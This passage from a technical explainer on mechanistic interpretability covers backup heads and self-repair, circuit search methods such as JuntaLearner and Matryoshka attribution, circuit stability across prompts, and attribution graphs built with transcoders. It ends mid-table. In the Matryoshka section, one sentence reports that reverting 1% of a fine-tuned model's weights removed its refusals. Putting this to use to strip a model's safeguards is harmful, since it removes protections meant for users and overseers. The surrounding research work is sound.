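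Part of this repair happens without any other component responding. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If nothing but this step comes after the head,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

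Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Then ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This part of self-repair is a side effect of the ablation and isn't evidence of a backup. But rescaling explains little of the self-repair in the IOI circuit, where the backups retained about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues kept the divisor fixed.

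Some repair comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this repair, but that they differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on at most 16% of the tokens they examined.

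They also speculate that true backups exist because several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one writes a signal that the job is done. In support, they found that the IOI backups also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation. But some types of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to have backups.

### Redundancy, teamwork and cancellation

Backups are only one reason single effects can mislead. The table shows three ways two components can combine. Each component has the value 1 in the intact network and 0 when removed. The last three columns give the drop in output.

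| Relationship | Output | Removing a | Removing b | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Work only together | a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancel out | a − b | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The single effects of the redundant components add up to 0, although removing both has an effect of 1. The single effects of the components that work only together add up to 2, twice their joint effect. The single effects of the cancelling components do add up to their joint effect, but someone who tested only the pair would conclude that neither component matters.

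As the AND and OR circuits showed, noising misses redundant components, and denoising misses components that work only together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* expresses the difference between them as

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction is how much a component's effect changes when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one. The paper measured it for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names.

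- **Redundant heads.** Restoring one Name Mover head raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, so it ranks 12th under noising. The four backups that resemble Name Mover heads rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.
- **Heads that work only together.** Nine heads that detect the repeated name or help to locate it all rank in the top 26 under noising. Under denoising, only one of them does. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads alone achieves little.
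- **Heads that cancel others.** Restoring either of the two heads that work against the right name lowers the logit difference, by 0.8 for one and 1.6 for the other. The harm they do depends on other heads. Ablating one particular S-Inhibition head halves it.

The two rankings agree much better when the prompts are similar. Their correlation was 0.51 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, and 0.92 when it only swapped the two names.

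Mueller recommends testing each component by both noising and denoising, and keeping any that has an effect in either test. This catches all three kinds of head in the IOI circuit, but it can still miss components in more complicated arrangements. Suppose the output is 1 if a and b are both active or if c is active. Noising a has no effect because c is still active, and denoising a has no effect because b is still inactive.

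The effects of single components also don't show which ones back each other up. Of the four backups that resemble Name Mover heads, three have about the same effect whether or not the Name Mover heads are present. Another backup's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Mover heads are removed.

Groups of heads can interact too. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but shift the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

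Effects also do not always pass along a chain of components. In an example that Mueller borrows from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but without the boulder the hiker would have survived anyway. Similarly, component A can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect the output, while A has almost no effect on the output. Mueller therefore advises reading each connection in a circuit as a claim about that connection only.

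### Why nobody tests every combination

Any subset of components can have a joint effect that can't be calculated from the effects of smaller subsets. The effect of removing three components together is the sum of three single effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. Each interaction is the effect of removing its components together, minus their single effects and any smaller interactions among them. Calculating all these terms takes eight runs per prompt, one for each subset of the three components, including the empty subset.

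Each additional component doubles the number of runs, so n components take 2ⁿ. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit would take about 67 million runs per prompt, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about 2 × 10⁴³.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested only a sample of subsets for completeness. Ablating random subsets, or whole classes of heads, affected the circuit and the full model similarly. But a search that added one head at a time to maximize the disagreement found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Even a careful choice of groups can thus miss important interactions.

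### Removing the known heads first

Gong and colleagues narrow the problem by looking only for components that back up a known group of heads. Their method, conditional co-ablation, has three steps.

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the known group, then ablate each candidate as well and measure the additional change.
3. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew.

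This takes two runs per candidate on each prompt, and the growth reflects all the interactions between that candidate and the known group. In the IOI circuit, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues started from other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than guessing, so the method wasn't merely detecting damage.

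They also prove that measuring single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. The evidence for the method in other settings is weaker. Across twelve tests with several types of head, its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head actually carried out.

### Holding witnesses fixed

Vaidyanathan and colleagues adapt Halpern's idea of holding facts fixed. They call the fixed components witnesses. To measure the effect of a set of components M, the experimenter patches M with its values from the corrupted prompt x′, while holding a set of downstream components W at their values from the clean prompt x:

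effect of M with witnesses W = Y(x, M(x), W(x)) − Y(x, M(x′), W(x))

This is ordinary noising when there are no witnesses, and the direct effect when every downstream component is a witness. Researchers rarely know which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many choices of M and W and call the result a witness-integrated set effect. On IOI, it reverses the order of the two groups of heads.

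| | Measured singly | With witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover heads | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup heads | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Without witnesses, removing the Name Mover heads changes little, so they are in Suzy's position. The backups can score as high as 0.74 because they are already partly active in the intact model, where Gong and colleagues measured a direct contribution of 0.57.

### Averaging over sets with JuntaLearner

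Averaging over enough random sets is too slow for large models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore built JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing.

1. Give every candidate head a score of zero.
2. Draw several sets of k heads by adding random noise to the scores and taking the k highest each time.
3. For each set, choose none, half or all of the candidates downstream of it as witnesses. The fraction stays the same throughout a run.
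4. Patch each set while holding its witnesses fixed, and measure how much the logit difference falls.
5. Use gradients to adjust the scores so that sets with large effects become more likely.
6. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. For GPT-2 small, k goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1.
7. Rank the heads by the gradients they received over the whole run.

Large sets can reveal a head and its backup together, and smaller sets help separate their contributions. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of candidates. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took at most 16 minutes per task, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. But on the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was slower than patching.

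JuntaLearner's circuits are only slightly better than those from exact patching of one head at a time. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 for kill, 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.48 for net over 15 combinations of model and task. Exact patching scored 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47.

Witnesses contributed little to this result. Starting with large sets improved every score on all three models, but holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the net score but lowered the other two. None of the three default configurations uses witnesses. One likely reason witnesses helped so little is that the tests let all the other components respond, so heads score well when removing them has an effect despite repair.

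### Learning an order with Matryoshka attribution

Matryoshka attribution (MAttr) also learns from sets of components, but it looks for sets that preserve the behaviour. For the random circuit size k at each training step, Arora and colleagues give each component a weight

α = σ(s + c)

where s is the component's learned score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They choose the constant c so that the weights add up to k. Each component's output becomes a blend of α parts of its normal value and 1 − α parts of its value on the corrupted prompt.

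For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. A larger k raises every weight, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. One training run therefore gives circuits of every size.

Arora and colleagues show that a single training step would on average give the same ranking as a form of integrated gradients. Further steps account for interactions, because each component's gradient depends on which others are mostly intact. They also applied the method to weights, and found that returning 1% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their values before fine-tuning was enough to stop the model refusing requests, while it kept its other capabilities.

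MAttr still gives each component only one number. It searches for a small circuit that preserves the behaviour, so if either of two components is enough, the circuit needs only one and the other may rank low. A method that searches for ways to destroy the behaviour, such as JuntaLearner, has to find both.

### Should a score allow for repair?

A score measured with repair blocked describes what a component did on that run, while one measured with repair allowed describes what the model would do without the component. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the Name Mover heads score about 0.85 with repair blocked and 0.28 with it allowed. Explaining why the model wrote "Mary" requires the larger figure, because these heads contributed much of that output, but someone planning to delete the heads needs the smaller one, because it includes the backups' response to the deletion.

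Both measurements are legitimate, and neither is the component's "true effect". Rushing and Nanda consider the true effect unclear when a head has a large direct effect but the model fully compensates for its removal. The same distinction helps with McGrath and colleagues' question about responsibility. The intact layer produced the output, while the backups explain why the model would still produce it without that layer.

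A score measured with repair blocked also depends on which components the experimenter holds fixed. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads that their method ranked highest, instead of the eight documented backups, the additional loss was 0.90 rather than 0.57. The total effect of losing the Name Mover heads then becomes about 1.18 instead of 0.85. A claim about what a component did should therefore name the components held fixed (the witnesses). Holding them fixed also puts the model in an unnatural state, because they keep outputs computed from a signal that the experimenter has since removed.

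When repair is allowed, a small effect may come from rescaling rather than a backup. Repair also varies so much between tokens that the gap between the two scores on one prompt poorly predicts the gap on another.

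## Does a circuit found on some prompts hold for others?

Researchers usually publish one circuit for a whole task, such as indirect object identification (IOI). They build it by combining results from many prompts, so it may not match what the model does on any single prompt.

### From single prompts to a task circuit

One way to combine results across prompts is to average each component's scores and keep the components with the highest averages. Another is to build a circuit for each prompt and keep the components that recur. Li and Subramani take the second approach. They keep the top K% of components by score on each prompt, and their task circuit contains every component that appears in at least P% of the resulting circuits.

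Both methods can hide differences between prompts. Suppose that in the small network with y = min(1, a + b), a is 0.8 and b is 0 on half the prompts, while a is 0 and b is 0.8 on the other half. Each single-prompt circuit contains only one component. Both components' scores average 0.4, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps both. Setting P to 50% also keeps both, while any higher value leaves the task circuit empty. The circuit with both components is perfectly faithful, even though each prompt uses only one of them.

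Li and Subramani may have found a real example in Gemma-2-2B. They described its activations in terms of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild an activation from a few active units. For IOI, 256 features appeared in at least half the single-prompt circuits, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own circuit instead reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, but each prompt's own circuit contained at least four times as many features as the shared set, so part of the difference may come from ablating more of the model.

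### Consistency and specificity

A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across prompts for a task, and specific if those parts matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani measured both properties in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions from ARC. For each task, they built circuits from 1,000 examples and tested them by ablation on 200 others. They scored the parts with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated the analysis with individual neurons as the parts.

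The table gives their results for K = 10% and P = 50%. Reuse is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating another task's circuit.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
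| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but barely specific. Neuron circuits are specific, but few of their neurons recur. Those that do still matter on most tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating them removed on average 49% more of the model's original accuracy than ablating a random set of the same size. On IOI, however, ablating the recurring neurons did not affect accuracy.

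The high reuse of larger components is weaker evidence than it seems that a circuit holds for other prompts. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a 10% circuit has about 24 components. On addition, nearly all the components EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks from the same 26 share at least 22, so high reuse was almost guaranteed. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These blocks may do general work that every task needs, in which case finding them repeatedly reveals little about how the model does any particular task.

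Even the components in one task's circuit but not another's were mostly not specific to their task. The exception was addition, where ablating such components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

The circuit found also depends on the scoring method. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both, divided by the number in at least one. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average index of 0.23. With that index, two circuits of 24 components each share nine. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

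### Resampling the prompts

A circuit can also change when researchers keep the method but draw a different sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a task circuit as a statistical estimate. Researchers use a limited number of prompts to estimate each edge's average effect over all possible prompts. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of patching every edge on individual prompts. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with plain edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

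To see how this variation affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard method for measuring sampling error. They made 100 new datasets by drawing from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and searched for a circuit on each. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones instead. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index under the bootstrap is above 0.8.

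These results are better evidence of unreliable searches than of a model with many equally good circuits. On average, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts, and two circuits that both miss important parts can easily differ from each other. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, and that some of it may come from small samples or approximation error.

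### Different circuits that do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour much better, and asked whether circuits that differ in structure also differ in function. In their main task, literal sequence copying, the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". In each of four conditions, all the tokens came from a different frequency band, based on how common they were in the model's training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands.

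Running the pruning algorithm ACDC on three samples of prompts per condition, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in all five models. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens were also larger. Someone who compared only the circuits' structures could conclude that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

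Transfer tests run each circuit on prompts from the other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits from the rarer bands are larger and contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

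They also started from a universal core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added edges from one band's circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, which they call transfer efficiency, was 97% in this model and ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models. If the added edges were specialized for one band, they should have helped much less on the others.

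Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as specific to one band. But in every model, the gain on that band equals the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to include many that several bands share. This would make their broad transfer less surprising. Stronger evidence is that in the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the difference on their own, so edges specific to one band were hardly needed.

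In another test, they copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But they patched at the layer where this worked best, which was late in the network (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example). By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, so the patch could work even if the model computed the answer differently in the two bands.

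A failure to find specialization means little unless the tests can detect it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case where they knew the model used two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt when it began with one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table when it began with another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that recall from the table depended on MLP blocks.

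In these six models, the average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a difference this large, but they might not detect a subtler one in an ordinary language model.

The main result also held for subject-verb agreement, where transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on that task, so the size difference seems specific to copying.

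### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The same circuit can get very different scores depending on whether the evaluation preserves only its edges or everything its components send. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, but not the edge from A to head C. In edge-level evaluation, B receives A's normal output and C receives A's output from a corrupted prompt. In source-level evaluation, both receive A's normal output because at least one of A's outgoing edges is in the circuit, so the evaluation tests a larger circuit than the one reported.

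The universal core in Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level. In Pythia-70M, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at the source level than at the edge level. Source-level evaluation makes the larger model's core look almost complete, although most of that accuracy depends on edges outside the core.

Bayat Makou and colleagues write that most circuit studies use source-level evaluation, and they recommend edge-level evaluation as the main measure. Their recommendation is right for claims about connections, but source-level evaluation is a reasonable test when a study claims only that a set of components is enough for the task.

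### Prompt families within IOI

Changing how common the tokens are does not change the structure of a copying task. Changing the order of the names in an IOI sentence may matter more, because the model can use their order to find the answer. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. Its method, ACC++, runs the model once per prompt and then works backwards.

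1. Start with the components that directly affect the right answer's logit.
2. For each attention head among them, split the head's input into contributions from earlier components, each along a single direction that the head's attention responds to.
3. Remove the contributions with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, until the head's attention weight on the chosen position falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there.
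4. Repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that matched the wording of the prompts.

One of the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small copies the right name in both groups of prompts but seems to use different information to find it. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same signal at the final "to", and the match leads the Name Mover head to attend to "Kelly". That signal can't identify the right name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because "Justin" comes first in the pair. On this prompt,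 the Name Mover head receives signals with vaguer labels, such as ones about tokens that repeat or complete a structure.

Franco and colleagues also studied IOI in four languages using the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Many components recurred across languages, but some signals between them were specific to one language.

The labels are the least certain part of this evidence. One language model wrote them and another judged them. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the labels passed a statistical test of whether they fitted the text that activated a signal better than they fitted random text. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The groups don't depend on the labels. ACC++ identifies what caused heads to attend where they did, but it doesn't directly test what produced the output.

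### Prompts on which the IOI circuit fails

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for ordinary prompts on which published circuits fail. They paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs for each task. For each pair, they ran the circuit with the activations outside it replaced by those from the corrupted prompt, then calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

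| Circuit | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit did worst on "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model strongly favoured "Tiffany", but the circuit's top three answers were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt. The greater-than circuit was much more reliable, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

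Six of the ten worst IOI cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Ten cases are weak evidence for this, especially as four of them use the same sentence about Erica and Justin. For that sentence, the circuit's top answer was "them" with three of the corrupted prompts and "Erica", the correct answer, with the fourth, so the failure depends on the corrupted prompt as well as the sentence.

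These tests were also harsher than the ones researchers had used to find the circuit. The original corrupted prompts changed only the names. In these tests, the place and object could change too, so the ablation also disrupted information the circuit was never meant to explain.

Testing a random sample of pairs can put an upper limit on how common such failures are. With 1,282 independent pairs, for example, the sample's 96th-percentile divergence has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. It is therefore a probable upper limit on the divergence for 95% of pairs of the kind sampled, but it does not limit how badly the circuit does on the other 5%.

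### One mechanism or several?

If circuits for the same task differ, the model may use different mechanisms for different prompts, or it may use one mechanism that many circuits describe equally well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that many circuits can pass the usual tests even without sampling error. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Two different algorithms also passed interchange tests perfectly. More data could not single out one explanation, because all of them already fitted every input. A large language model has far more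 inputs to test, but it also has far more possible circuits.

A transfer test can help decide whether a model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of prompt. The researcher extracts several circuits from each kind to see how much they vary between repeated searches. The researcher then runs every circuit on both kinds at the edge level. If the circuits work only on the kind of prompt they came from, as in the positive control, the model is using different parts for each. If they work equally well on both, as they nearly did across frequency bands, their different structures are not evidence of different mechanisms.

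Successful transfer doesn't rule out two redundant pathways that are both active on every prompt. On prompt Q in the small network, a alone and b alone each produce 0.8 of the full output of 1. Both circuits would transfer perfectly to other prompts like Q, even though they are separate parts of the network. A researcher can detect this redundancy only by ablating the parts that distinguish the circuits, first separately and then together. If most of the output remains after each separate ablation but not after the joint one, the pathways are redundant. If most of it remains after the joint ablation too, the differences between the circuits were unimportant. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not run this test, and they acknowledge that their results are also compatible with several independent pathways.

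Transfer tests can also miss cases where two circuits have the same edges but use them to carry different signals, as Franco and colleagues suggest happens in IOI. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not look for such differences. A suitable test for IOI would keep only the signals traced on one order of the names and run the model on sentences with the other order. If the labels are right, a circuit that selects the second of two names should fail when the correct name comes first. Franco and colleagues did not run this test, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 small has two ways of finding the name or one that ACC++ describes in two ways.

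## What does an attribution graph show about one prompt?

Even a faithful circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks reveals little about what those parts compute. An attribution graph shows the model's computation on a single prompt in more detail. Its nodes are small units that researchers can often label, such as "a number ending in 6", and each edge gives the influence of one unit on another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed Anthropic's version of the method in *Circuit Tracing*, using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a commercial model at the time.

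### Transcoders

Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the activations in terms of features, which are directions that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing.

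Sparse autoencoders find features in activations, but they don't show how an MLP block turns some features into others. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that each feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the whole block with a wide, sparse network that predicts the block's output from its input. The transcoder's features then replace the neurons.

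Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature i reads the residual stream x(l) at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

aᵢ = JumpReLU(eᵢ · x(l))

m̂(l) = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ(l), over all features i in layers up to l

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation, eᵢ is the direction it reads, dᵢ(l) is the vector it writes to layer l, and m̂(l) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training reduces the prediction error while penalising active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

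### From a replacement model to a local one

A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of every MLP block. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But a model that predicts a different token on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining any particular output.

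Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace each MLP block's output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is whatever the prediction missed at that layer and token.
3. Fix the error terms, the attention patterns (the weights that heads put on each position) and the numbers that normalisation steps divide by at their recorded values.

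Every activation and logit now matches the original exactly on this prompt. The errors and attention patterns would be different on another prompt, so the match holds "only on the given input" (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

### Why the edges add up

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

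A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two in the local replacement model. An embedding or error term has no separate activation, so its edge is simply its contribution.

The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, eₜ · x, because the residual stream x is the sum of the token's embedding, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. Each MLP output is a sum of feature contributions and an error term. With its attention pattern fixed, a head multiplies earlier residual streams by constants and matrices, so its output splits into the same kinds of terms. The dot product of eₜ with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, and each of these is one edge.

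Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 1 and four sources.

| Source | Activation | Connection | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Feature B | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Token embedding | | | 0.4 |
| Error term | | | 0.2 |
| Total input | | | 1.5 |

The input is above the threshold, so the target's activation is 1.5. Without feature A, the input would be 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the activation would drop by 1.5 to 0, rather than by 1.2. The sum is exact for the target's input, but the effect of removing a feature on the target's activation also depends on the threshold.

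The connection strength can change with the prompt too. If A's influence arrives through a head that puts an attention weight of 0.5 on A's position, the connection of 0.6 is 0.5 × 1.2. On a prompt where the head's attention weight on that position is 0.1, the connection would be 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. Only the virtual weight, the part of the connection that runs directly along the residual stream, depends on the model's weights alone.

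The connection is also a gradient, computed while holding fixed every nonlinear step before the target's threshold. Holding the softmax fixed prevents the saturation that makes ordinary gradients misleading, but it also removes any effect a source has by changing attention patterns.

### Pruning and grouping

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the scaled edges along each path and add up the paths. If M is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other is

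M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the absolute values add up to 2.1, so A supplies 1.2/2.1, or 57%, of the target's input. If the target supplies half of a logit's input and A supplies another 10% directly, A's influence on the logit is 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.39. This score measures how much A takes part, but not whether it raises or lowers the logit.

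With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. It reduces the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group them by hand into supernodes. For example, Ameisen and colleagues group three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because all that matters when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG" is that the word starts with D.

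This grouping is laborious, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the work. Ameisen and colleagues also tried clustering, but no automated strategy covered all the groupings they needed. They left necessary but "boring" features, such as one for "this is a math problem", out of their published diagrams, and chose not to measure whether the diagrams alone are enough to produce the output.

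### Adding 36 and 59

The attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" shows Claude 3.5 Haiku working out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths. Ameisen and colleagues labeled the graph's features by plotting each feature's activations on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

- On the tokens for 36 and 59, some features respond to the last digit and others to the exact or approximate size of the number.
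- At the equals sign, "lookup table" features respond to combinations. One of them responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.
- These feed features for properties of the sum, such as "ends in 5" and "is about 92". Together they activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

The lookup step is there because no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature's input from the numbers x and y has the form f(x) + g(y), so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that is active on both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, where the sum isn't 5. Features that detect narrower combinations provide the intermediate step between the numbers and their sum.

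Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by multiplying the activations of one feature group at a time by −1 and running the rest of the model.

| Group suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6", on the token 36 | The last-digit path weakens, the size path stays mostly intact, and the model answers 98 |
| "Ends in 9", on the token 59 | The model answers 91 |
| "About 30" or "about 59" | The size path weakens and the last-digit path is unaffected |
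| Lookup feature for 6 plus 9 | The answer spreads over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | The answer spreads over a wider range |

The answer of 98 keeps the right tens digit and changes only the last digit, which is strong evidence for separate paths. The exact wrong answer is weak evidence of how the model normally adds, partly because a feature's activation is never negative without intervention. Ameisen and colleagues also warn against "numerology", such as the idea that the model replaced the missing 6 with a second 9 because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the 9 is missing, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answers 91.

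The plots of all 10,000 sums helped the researchers label features more accurately. From ordinary text examples alone, they had thought the lookup feature for 6 plus 9 detected sums ending in 5. Researchers can't plot every input for most other behaviours, so labels for features such as "harmful request" are probably less precise.

In a joint review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs of the same task show lookup tables. They suggest that transcoders "shatter" such geometric structure because training rewards preserving information but not its shape. They also call the graphs "execution traces", because a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes x + y.

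### An exact sum can still be the wrong explanation

The local replacement model matches the original model by construction on the prompt it was built for, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. So the match is no evidence that the features and edges are right. In the small network with y = min(1, a + b), a and b are both 0.8 on prompt Q, and the output is 1. Each of the first three formulas below also gives 1 on Q, but they predict different results when components are removed.

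| Formula | Drop from removing a | Drop from removing both |
|---|---|---|
| a + 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
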